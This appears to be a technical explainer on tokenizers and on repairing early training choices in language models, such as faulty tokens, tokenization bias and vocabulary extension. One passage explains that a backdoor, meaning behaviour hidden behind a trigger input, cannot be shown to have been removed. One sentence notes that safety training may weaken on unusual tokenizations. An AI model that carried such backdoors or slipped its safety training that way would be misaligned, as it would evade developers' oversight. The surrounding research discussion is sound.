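# Repairing Early Training Decisions in Language Models After Pretraining

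## What is fixed early in training, and what counts as repair

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first choose how to cut text into pieces and how to lay out the network. They then train the network on trillions of pieces, starting with a broad corpus and later using selected data, instructions and rewards. Each later stage starts from the weights (the learned numbers inside the network) that the previous stage produced, so early choices affect all the training that follows.

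Some of these choices turn out to be wrong, and others become outdated. A vocabulary built around English cuts other languages into many small fragments, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run in them. A training corpus may hold material that developers later wish they had left out. They can train a new model from the beginning, but that is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights that the Allen Institute for AI built in about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Many current models are far larger. The cheaper alternative is repair, in which developers change one early choice in the finished model and try to keep the rest.

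### The tokenizer

Pretraining cannot begin without a tokenizer, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. Developers run it on a sample corpus before they train any network. Each word starts as a string of characters plus an end-of-word mark. The program repeatedly counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. The developers choose only the number of merges, and the vocabulary size is that number plus the number of starting symbols.

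The code in that paper includes a toy corpus that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The first three merges are shown below, with a dot marking the end of a word.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "newest" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | n e w e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· |

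The count of nine comes from the six occurrences of "newest" and the three of "widest". Several pairs tie at nine, and the code picks the first one it finds. Three merges reduce the corpus from 95 symbols to 68 and increase the vocabulary from 11 entries to 14. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "lowest", which isn't in the corpus, becomes l, o, w, est·.

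The procedure doesn't use meaning or grammar. The ending "est" became a unit because it was common in that sample, and a different sample would have produced different units. The mix of text used to build a tokenizer therefore matters long afterwards. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has 200,000 ordinary tokens taken from the earlier Llama 4 model, and the sample behind them was 35% code, 35% multilingual text, 15% mathematics and 15% English. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) observes that many developers reuse an existing tokenizer by default. Olmo 3, for example, uses a descendant of one from OpenAI. The earliest decision in a model is therefore often one that another company made for a different model. *Motif 3* (2026) is an exception, with a new tokenizer trained for a run of 12.5 trillion tokens.

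### Architecture, embeddings and the output layer

The architecture sets the number of layers, the width of the vectors passed between them, the form of attention (the operation through which each token's vector uses information from earlier tokens) and how token positions are encoded. It also sets the input embedding, which converts tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which converts vectors into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

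A token is only a number in a list, while the network computes with vectors. At the input, the model takes token number *i* and looks up row *i* of a large matrix; that row is the token's embedding. The model body, meaning all the layers in between, turns the embeddings of the passage into a final vector *h*. The output layer is a second matrix with one row *u* per token, and the score of each candidate is the dot product of its row with *h*:

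score(*i*) = *u*ᵢ · *h*

probability(*i*) = exp(score(*i*)) / Σⱼ exp(score(*j*))

The softmax denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits.

If an engineer swaps the vocabulary and changes nothing else, row 1,001 might stand for "est·" instead of "the". The input lookup for "est·" then returns the vector learned for "the", and a final vector that used to make the model print "the" makes it print "est·". Engineers can move the rows of strings that both vocabularies contain, but a new string has no row in either matrix. Even a correctly moved row fits less well than before, because its token now appears next to different tokens and competes with different alternatives. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić,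 2024) therefore describes a model as "bound" to its tokenizer.

The model body, however, keeps its shape and weights. In Muse Glimmer, each of the two matrices has 202,048 rows of 6,656 numbers, or about 1.34 billion weights, so together they hold roughly 9% of the model's 29.6 billion. The share is larger in smaller models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models. In the one with a nominal 7 billion weights, the two matrices make up 23% of the actual total.

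A smaller vocabulary therefore saves memory but splits the same text into more tokens. The K2 Team cut the vocabulary of its smallest model from 250,624 tokens to 64,256. With the larger vocabulary, the two matrices would have needed about 770 million weights, nearly as many as the 881 million in the rest of the network. Because its texts now took up more tokens, the team had to lengthen the context window (the amount of text the model takes in at once) from 32,000 tokens to 40,000 in the next training stage to avoid truncating its data.

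### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Pretraining starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token throughout a very large corpus, and after each batch an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens during this stage. It acquired most of its factual knowledge and general command of language then, along with the model-specific representations its layers use to pass information to each other.

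Midtraining continues the same task on better data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and posttraining, normally smaller than the first and larger than the second. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually falls towards zero during this phase. The tokenizer and nearly all of the architecture carry over, though developers sometimes adjust a setting. The K2 Team extended the context window from 8,000 tokens to 512,000 and raised a constant in the position encoding from 500,000 to 10 million to accommodate the longer window. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an extension from 4,096 tokens to 65,536 with that constant unchanged.

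Post-training turns this base model into an assistant through worked examples, human or automatic preferences, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the whole sequence as post[mid[pre[random]]]. Pretraining starts from a randomly initialized network, and each later stage starts from the model the previous stage produced.

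Of the 56 days for Olmo 3, about 47 went into the base model and 9 into post-training. Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington and Meta argues from this kind of disparity in his lecture slides, *Rethinking Pretraining*, that almost everything a model can do comes from pretraining and that later stages mostly expose and control it. He partly supports this with an experiment in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples achieved about 80% of what a much more elaborate alignment procedure did. He concedes that very large reinforcement learning runs may be evidence against his view.

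Token counts are a rough guide to influence. The K2 Team included 70 billion tokens of recorded coding sessions in midtraining, well under 1% of the total, and in every session the project happened to be in a folder named "/workspace". In tests with the project elsewhere, the model kept looking for that folder and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team switched to sessions with varied folders for the last midtraining stage. The fault was visible, had an obvious cause and was found while training was still under way, which is true of few of the problems covered in later sections.

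### Two ways of training a finished model further

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an already trained model, often on new data. In the same K2-Horizon run, for example, the team changed the data mix after 7.05 trillion tokens, kept the weights, discarded the optimizer's running statistics, and raised the learning rate from almost zero back to its peak over 1,000 steps. They then trained on another 8.05 trillion tokens. Most repairs include a much shorter version of this procedure. Continued pretraining changes all the weights, including those nobody wanted to change, so there is always a risk that the model will forget some of what it learned earlier.

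Distillation gives the model a richer target. Ordinary training supplies one correct next token; in distillation a second model, the teacher, supplies its probabilities for all the candidates, and the student learns to match them. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σᵢ *p*(teacher, *i*) × log [ *p*(teacher, *i*) / *p*(student, *i*) ],

which is zero when the two distributions agree. Muse Glimmer learned in this way from Muse Spark, a larger Meta model. Its developers stored only the teacher's 256 highest scores at each position and trained on the divergence alone for the first 95% of pretraining. They then switched to the real next tokens, to correct the bias that comes from cutting off the rest of the list.

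In repair work, the teacher is often the original model and the student a copy with one altered part, so the training signal is the behaviour the engineer hopes to preserve. But the formula compares the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, so they must share a vocabulary, which they no longer do after a change of tokenizer.

### Comparing models across tokenizers

The same difficulty affects measurement. The standard training loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer with longer tokens has fewer and harder predictions to make on the same text. Researchers therefore divide by bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, since their number does not depend on the tokenizer:

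bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (average bits of loss per token)

One model might split a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens at a loss of 3.2 bits each, while another splits it into 200 tokens at 3.8 bits each. The first model has the lower loss per token, but the second has the lower loss per byte, 0.76 bits against 0.80, which means it can encode the passage in fewer bits.

*Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls bits per byte directly comparable across tokenizers, which is the common view, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They found that untrained models that give every token the same probability got different scores, and that a vocabulary of about 24,000 did best on English web text. Across 85 versions of one network trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, bits per byte on a benchmark's own text correlated only weakly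 with the benchmark score, between +0.02 and −0.30 on four tests. Part of the reason is that bits per byte also depends on how well the model predicts the format of a correct answer, while accuracy depends only on which answer it picks.

Bits per byte is still a sound measure of how many bits a model needs to encode a given text. The objection about head starts applies only to repairs that replace the tokenizer. After such a repair, an improvement in bits per byte may come from the new vocabulary itself, and only task scores can show whether the model kept its abilities.

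### Four tests of a repair

*Recovery* is the share of the original ability that the repaired model has. Raw scores flatter a repair, because guessing already earns points, so the fair figure subtracts chance from both sides:

recovery = (repaired − chance) ÷ (original − chance)

Minixhofer and colleagues moved Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to the tokenizer of the older GPT-2. Its average score on five English benchmarks fell from 76.9 to 73.0 immediately after the swap, then rose to 74.9 after training on 800 million tokens. Guessing would score about 35, so the model had roughly 91% of its original margin over guessing after the swap and 95% after the training. Recovery was lower than average on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the final score was 54.4, compared with 59.6 originally, a recovery of 85%. The researchers also gave the unaltered model the same extra training,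 and its average barely changed (76.8), so the remaining gap comes from the swap.

The amount of training a repair needs is meaningful only as a share of the original training. 800 million tokens is about 0.015% of the 5.5 trillion used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. That figure leaves out the auxiliary network that Minixhofer and colleagues first had to train to predict the new embeddings. They say earlier methods typically needed hundreds of billions of tokens, or a few per cent or more of the same pretraining total.

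*Durability* is whether a repair survives further training, which depends on what the engineer changed. A new vocabulary is part of the model's structure, so later training cannot bring the old one back. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a model with an enlarged vocabulary that went through the usual midtraining and post-training as a drop-in replacement for the original. If a repair changes only the values of the weights, further training changes those same weights and may undo it.

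*Checkability* is whether anyone can tell that the repair worked. This is easy to check for a lost ability, because a tester can run the benchmark. It is much harder when the repair is meant to remove something. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input is present, so a tester would have to rule out every possible trigger to show that it has gone. With a vocabulary the size of Muse Glimmer's, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ sequences of just five tokens. Failing to find the behaviour is some evidence that it has gone, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the tester searched.

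A decision can be hard to undo in two senses. The first is that undoing it can take a lot of computing. With a poor tokenizer, for example, engineers know what success looks like, can measure how far they are from it, and can reach it with enough computing, at worst by training the model again. The second is that developers may be unable to show that they have undone it. A short round of training might remove a backdoor completely, but the developers could not prove that it had, even with more computing. Even a new model trained from scratch is free of the backdoor only if the developers know which documents to leave out.

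## What a tokenizer gets wrong, and what can be fixed without retraining

A tokenizer can cause five kinds of fault in the model trained with it. It hides the spelling of words, groups the digits of numbers inconsistently, uses more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others, leaves some tokens almost untrained, and distorts predictions when a prompt stops partway through a token. Engineers can reduce all of these except the difference between languages by changing how text enters or leaves the finished model, without modifying its weights.

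### Hidden spelling and misaligned digits

The vector that a model looks up for a token doesn't show which letters the token contains, so the model has to learn spelling indirectly. GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so the two words share no tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites pairs like this as a possible reason why models learn to spell at all, since spelling is a general way to connect such related words.

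Models learn well this way, but incompletely. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on repeating every token in their vocabularies, spelling it out and counting its characters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which had the lowest failure rate, correctly repeated and spelled about 90% of its 248,320 tokens.

Numbers have a related problem. Before a tokenizer applies any merges, it cuts text into chunks by a fixed rule, usually at spaces and punctuation. In Llama 3.1, that rule groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. The sum below, from the tests by Zheng and colleagues, is shown cut from the left and from the right.

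| | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

When a tokenizer groups digits from the right, each group of the answer depends only on the matching groups in the two numbers being added and a carry. When it groups them from the left and the answer has one more digit than those numbers, the groups no longer line up. The model then has to combine parts of neighbouring groups in a way that depends on the length of the numbers.

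### Languages that need more tokens

A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed number of places, and languages that were rare in the sample corpus get few of them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) counts tokens per word in translations of the same sentences. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and five other languages almost into single characters. The same sentence therefore takes up more of the context window in those languages, and the model needs more steps to generate it.

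### Tokens that were hardly ever trained

Developers usually build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string can be common enough in the first to get its own token but almost never appear in the second. The merging procedure also leaves behind fragments that are rarely used once they have been merged into longer tokens. For example, GPT-2 has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", which rarely appears outside that name. The vectors for such tokens stay close to their initial values, and a model may produce nonsense when its input contains one. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space because most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it.

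Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect these tokens from the weights. Training updates an input embedding only when its token appears in the text. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the embedding of an unused token ends up close to zero. The output layer behaves differently, because every training step lowers the scores of all the tokens that weren't the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all get the same push, and their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows *u* of tokens known to be unused and measured how far every other row pointed away from that average:

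distance(*i*) = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ref) ÷ (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ref‖)

They then took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. In OLMo v1.7, they tested the whole vocabulary as a check, and the most suspicious 2% included more than 90% of the under-trained tokens.

Confirmed cases usually made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The best evidence about the cause comes from models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same corpus, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo v1.7 used the same tokenizer with different training data and had 178. GPT-2 XL had 67, while GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200. So reusing another developer's tokenizer, which is common practice, measurably increases the number of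 these tokens.

Developers can prevent some under-trained tokens when they build the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers that share the first 90% of their entries. One fills the last 10% with word fragments and the other with multi-word phrases. The model trained with the second tokenizer had far fewer under-trained tokens.

More recent counts are much higher, mainly because the test is harder. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, between 11.9% of tokens (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (the older Mistral-7B) failed at least one of the three tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 31B at 13.8%. Between 15% and 29% of these failures involved only counting characters. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 tokens, while the 70B version, with the same vocabulary, failed on 15,878. Many of the failures therefore reflect the limits of a smaller model rather than a neglected token.

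The errors can still matter in ordinary use. One model that Tang and colleagues tested has a faulty token, "fortawesome", a string connected with a library of icons. The model described the icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

### Tokenization bias

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OLMo 2 1B. A user types "Hello wor" and expects the model to finish "world". The tokenizer splits the prompt into two tokens, "Hello" and " wor", and the model then gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. If the prompt is only "Hello", the model gives the single token " world" a probability of 0.03, about 60 times higher, even though the user has typed none of the word.

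This happens because the tokenizer always turns " world" into one token. The training data contained "Hello world" many times, but never as the sequence "Hello", " wor", "ld". The model therefore learned that when " wor" is a separate token, the word is not "world". This is correct for the training text, but here the break after " wor" exists only because the user stopped typing.

The user wants a probability over text:

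P("ld" follows "Hello wor") = P(text starts with "Hello world") ÷ P(text starts with "Hello wor")

After "Hello", the token " world" alone contributes 0.03 to the top of this fraction. Suppose all the other ways to continue " wor", such as "work" and "worry", add up to 0.01. The correct probability would then be 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 75%, but the model gave 0.05%.

English speakers rarely notice this, because tokens seldom run across a space and most prompts end with a whole word. (A prompt that ends with a space does cause trouble, since the space normally belongs to the next token.) In other kinds of text, boundaries fall inside tokens more often. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. The range was 3% to 38% in German, which joins words into long compounds, and 16% to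 68% for the boundaries after punctuation marks in program code.

Xu and colleagues measured the damage by asking models to repeat a sentence and supplying the start of the repetition, which stopped at a word boundary in the middle of a token. In one Chinese sentence, the words for "is" and "a" form a single token. When the prompt stopped after "is", Qwen3-32B left out "a" and went straight to the noun. Across models and types of text, accuracy on this trivial task was 61 to 96 percentage points lower than when the prompt stopped at a token boundary. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

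Researchers use the same name for a related effect, in which a string becomes more probable because it has its own token. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates that this multiplies the string's probability by about 18 (2.88 nats, or natural-logarithm units). The effect was smaller in larger models, but in the largest ones tested, with up to 850 million weights, it did not shrink during training.

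### Sampling one byte at a time

Token healing is an older remedy for prompts that end partway through a token. The software removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose a replacement, accepting only tokens that begin with the removed text. This works for "Hello wor", but other prompts require removing more than one token, and there is no way to know in advance how many.

ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, considers every possibility instead. For "Hello wor" it works as follows.

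1. The program lists the token sequences whose text begins with "Hello wor", allowing only the last token to run past the end of the prompt.
2. It removes every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. A sequence is valid if turning it into text and tokenizing that text again gives the same sequence. With byte-pair encoding, it is enough to check each pair of neighbouring tokens and see whether a merge would cross the boundary between them.
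3. The model computes the probability of each remaining sequence.
4. The program picks one sequence at random in proportion to these probabilities, and the model carries on from there in ordinary tokens.

| Candidate | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello", " world" | yes | matches the prompt, and the tokenizer produces it |
| "Hello", " work" | yes | matches the prompt, and the tokenizer produces it |
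| "Hello", " wor" | yes | covers rarer words in which " wor" really is a separate token |
| "Hello", " wor", "ld" | no | the tokenizer would merge the last two tokens |
| "Hello", " there" | no | does not match the prompt |

The last step can also produce single bytes, which makes an ordinary model behave like one that writes a byte at a time. If a sequence ends exactly where the prompt does, the program first extends it by one token. It then groups the sequences by the byte that follows the prompt and adds up the probabilities in each group. It draws a byte according to these totals, updates the list of sequences and repeats.

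The validity check in the second step makes the method practical. The number of token sequences that spell a given text grows exponentially with its length, but nearly all of them are invalid. Only the last few bytes of the prompt can be tokenized in more than one valid way. On passages of 100 characters, the model had to process 24.2 tokens on average, compared with 23.5 without the correction. Without the check, it would have had to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

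Hayase and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 English documents cut off at random points, using OLMo 2 1B. With ordinary tokenization, the model's top choice for the next character was right 29.5% of the time. The best form of token healing raised this to 76.3%, and ByteSampler to 81.6%. Its loss was 0.87 bits per character, almost the same as the 0.85 that the model achieves on whole tokens, while the uncorrected figure was 6.94. Xu and colleagues ran their repetition task with both remedies on Qwen3-32B, with these accuracies:

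| Text | Prompt stops between tokens | Prompt stops inside a token | Inside a token, with token healing | Inside a token, with ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| German | 89.5% | 16.4% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Code | 88.5% | 5.1% | 94.1% | 100% |

Correcting only the end of the prompt takes no measurable extra time. Writing everything byte by byte is about five times slower than normal, because the model runs once per byte instead of once per token.

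Bytes also give models with different tokenizers a common unit. Hayase and colleagues measured how post-training had changed the next-byte scores of OLMo 2 1B. They then added that difference to the next-byte scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, without changing either model's weights. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55% to 77%, even though the post-trained OLMo model scored only 52% by itself.

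ByteSampler fixes the distortion at the end of a prompt but none of the tokenizer's other faults. It leaves the earlier part of the prompt in its usual tokens, so the model still gets no direct information about spelling, digits are grouped as before, and under-trained tokens keep their poor embeddings. Languages that need many tokens still need them. The method also preserves the model's probabilities over text, including any bias toward strings that have their own token. Models trained on bytes from the start may spell better, but converting a token model this way doesn't give it that ability.

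There are two smaller limits. The calculation ignores any probability the model gives to invalid sequences, though in the OLMo 2 models this changed the loss by less than 0.03%. The program also doesn't support some tokenizers, including those of Gemma 3 and Kimi K2.

### Replacing faulty tokens in the input

If a token has a poor embedding, the software can spell the same string with other tokens. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge that creates each faulty token. In Qwen3.8-27B this fixed 41% of the faulty tokens but broke 6.5% of the working ones, so the total number of faulty tokens rose. One faulty token was "rastructure", which the tokenizer also needs to form the working token "Infrastructure".

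The final method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer as it is. For each faulty token, it searches for sequences of working tokens that spell the same string, tests up to eight of them on the model and stores the best. When the faulty token appears in an input, the software replaces it with the stored sequence. Inputs without a faulty token reach the model unchanged, so working tokens can't get worse. GlitchPatch fixed 85% of faulty tokens on average across the ten models, while three rival methods that act inside the model fixed between 25% and 71%.

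The gain in practical tasks was smaller. Tang and colleagues had five models answer questions about names that contained faulty tokens, copy the names exactly and complete code that used them. Accuracy rose from 45% to 68% after the repair. The unrepaired tokens alone could not account for all the remaining errors, so a token can pass the three basic tests and still cause errors.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the faulty tokens have no substitute because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of working tokens can spell. The stored list also applies only to one exact set of weights, so engineers have to rebuild it after any further training, which takes between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight processors.

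### How well models read unusual tokenizations

Substitution requires the model to understand text split into tokens in ways that never occurred in its training. Zheng and colleagues tested this ability in three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They kept the wording of every prompt but changed its tokenization, either by randomly splitting its tokens into smaller ones or by splitting everything into single characters. The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

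| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures don't subtract the score a model could get by guessing, and this matters most for the weakest model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters, keeping 42% of its raw score but only about 14% of its margin over guessing. Qwen 2.5 kept about 96% of its margin on the same test, so the main result holds for the stronger model.

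A likely reason is that ordinary text already contains many words that span several tokens, such as rare names and technical terms. According to *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda posted online, the early layers learn to combine these tokens into one vector, close to the one the word would have as a single token. Later layers can then work with whole words however the text was split.

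When Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 questions split into single characters, however, the models answered in garbled text, such as "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common in English. Most of the improvement came during the first stage of post-training, when the models were trained on example instructions and responses.

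To find out why, they trained a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, on such examples and varied the procedure. In the standard version, 79% of the words in its answers were common English words. When they removed the formatting that separates the user's instruction from the response, the share fell to 7%. When they kept the formatting but replaced the instruction with the first part of an ordinary response, so that the model was only continuing a text, the share was 18%. To answer mostly in common English words, the model needed both formatting that marked the start of the response and a change of speaker at that point.

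Two further tests suggest that the base model understands the text but copies its apparent style. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B both succeeded more than 90% of the time when asked to repeat a word split into unusual tokens and correct any typing errors. But both did little better than chance when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which one was really misspelled and the other was only split unusually. So both versions seem to treat odd tokenization as bad spelling. A base model continues a text in the same style and produces more bad spelling, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained to answer fluently however the question is written.

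This also explains why models can read unusual token splits well but still fail to complete "Hello wor". To complete it, the model has to produce an unusual sequence of tokens, and training has made such sequences unlikely. In a chat, a marker separates the user's message from the reply, so the model rarely has to finish a token the user started. The problem mostly affects code completion and other uses in which the model directly continues the user's text.

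The tolerance is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six tasks. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its original score on average, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already broke into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits that kept the number of tokens about the same, so longer input wasn't the main cause.

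They also tried light further training on English questions tokenized in many ways and describe it as an effective remedy, but their figures only partly support this. Qwen3's accuracy on randomly split text rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but its accuracy on normally tokenized text rose by about as much, from 78.3% to 81.8%. The relative loss stayed near 8.6%, so the model got better at the task but no more tolerant of unusual splits.

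Safety training may also hold less well on unusual tokenizations.

### Choosing better cuts for a task

Since a model can read other tokenizations, engineers can choose one that suits the task. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right instead of the left raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining. Much of the model's apparent weakness in arithmetic therefore came from how the digits were grouped. Some newer tokenizers already group from the right, so models that use them gain nothing from this change.

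Splitting the input into single characters helped the same model with tasks that depend on spelling or punctuation. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. But the splitting lowered the model's score on the general benchmarks by about a fifth. Someone therefore has to choose which inputs, or parts of an input, to split, and Zheng and colleagues leave automating that choice to future work.

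No way of splitting Tamil or Telugu text into existing tokens makes it much shorter in tokens. All these methods use tokens already in the vocabulary, and Ghosh and Jyothi note that few texts have a tokenization shorter than the standard one. To reduce the token count much further in these languages, engineers have to add new tokens, for which the model has no trained embeddings.

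## Adding tokens to a trained model

Engineers add tokens when a model has to work in a language or technical field that its vocabulary covers poorly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B has 131,072 tokens, but only 1,569 of them contain Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) added 25,600 Hindi tokens, which reduced the average number of tokens per Hindi word from 1.95 to 1.25. In *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment*, Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025) added 30,000 tokens to eBay's version of Llama 3.1 8B for online retail, where brand names and product codes break into many pieces. Inputs for some tasks became 20% shorter, while the larger matrices slowed each step by only 1%.

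Each new token needs a merge rule in the tokenizer and a row in both the input embedding and the output layer. If the two share a matrix, the token needs only one row.

### Merge rules that work

The usual way to choose new tokens is to train a second tokenizer on the new kind of text and append the tokens that the original lacks. Some of these tokens can never appear in the extended tokenizer's output. If the existing merges already build "information" from "inform" and "ation", the tokenizer will not produce a newly added "infor" or "mation" when it processes that word. In *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) added 32,000 tokens to Qwen 2.5's tokenizer in this way for each of 70 languages. On average, the merges could not produce 10.5% of the new tokens, and 20.9% did not occur in 10,000 documents of the language.

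Their alternative resumes the original merging procedure on the new text, starting from the existing merges. The tokenizer can then produce every new token, and only 7.0% of the new tokens went unused. With the same number of added tokens, the usual method needed 9.6% more tokens to encode the same text.

### Starting values

The new rows need some numbers before training can improve them. There are three common choices, where *n* is the size of the old vocabulary and *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the old tokens that spell the new one:

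random: *e*(new) = small random numbers around zero

mean of all: *e*(new) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ *e*ᵢ

mean of pieces: *e*(new) = (1/*k*) × [ *e*(*t*₁) + … + *e*(*t*ₖ) ]

Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, argued for the mean of all, and a widely used software library, Hugging Face Transformers, now applies it by default with a little added noise. The mean of pieces is the rule in Gee, Rigutini and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Vocabulary Transfer for Language Model Compression*. Their example is "interferon", which the older model BERT splits into "inter", "fer" and "on". With invented vectors of two numbers each, the calculation looks like this:

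| Token | Vector | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|
| inter | (8, 6) | 10 |
| fer | (9, 0) | 9 |
| on | (−8, 6) | 10 |
| interferon (mean) | (3, 4) | 5 |

The first number is (8 + 9 − 8) ÷ 3 = 3 and the second is (6 + 0 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4. The mean is much shorter than any of the pieces because they point in different directions and partly cancel out.

Gee and colleagues gave BERT a vocabulary built from medical reports, which cut the average sentence from 31 tokens to 21. They trained the model briefly on that text and then on a task of spotting harmful drug effects. With its old vocabulary, BERT scored 90.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy. With the new vocabulary, it scored the same when each new token's row started as the mean of the rows for its old pieces, but 82.6 when the new rows started from random values. The task only required BERT to classify sentences, so the experiment provides little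 evidence about the output layer, where a bad row does more damage.

### How one new row can disturb every prediction

Hewitt added the tokens "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the smallest GPT-2 and initialized their embeddings with small random vectors. Given the prompt "Dogs are great because they are", the model generated "Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Frodo Aragorn".

The softmax explains why. Let *Z* be the sum of exp(score) over the old vocabulary. A new token with output row *u* adds one term to that sum, so the probability of every old token becomes

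new probability = old probability × *Z* ÷ [ *Z* + exp(*u* · *h*) ]

Only differences between scores affect the softmax, so nothing in training keeps the scores near zero. In some models they all drift far below it. A row of zeros always scores exactly zero, which then beats everything else. Suppose a model has three tokens, with scores of −10, −11 and −12:

| Token | Before the addition | New row of zeros | New row is the mean of all |
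|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.5% | 0.005% | 53.4% |
| B | 24.5% | 0.002% | 19.7% |
| C | 9.0% | 0.001% | 7.2% |
| new | | 99.99% | 19.7% |

Starting a new token at the mean of all the old embeddings avoids this because its score is always the average of the old scores, here −11. Hewitt proves that such a token adds at most *Z*/*n* to the sum, so its probability can't exceed 1/(*n* + 1). That limit is 25% in the toy model and 0.002% with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Adding more tokens weakens the guarantee. By the same arithmetic, 25,600 new tokens in Nemotron could together take up to 16% of the probability.

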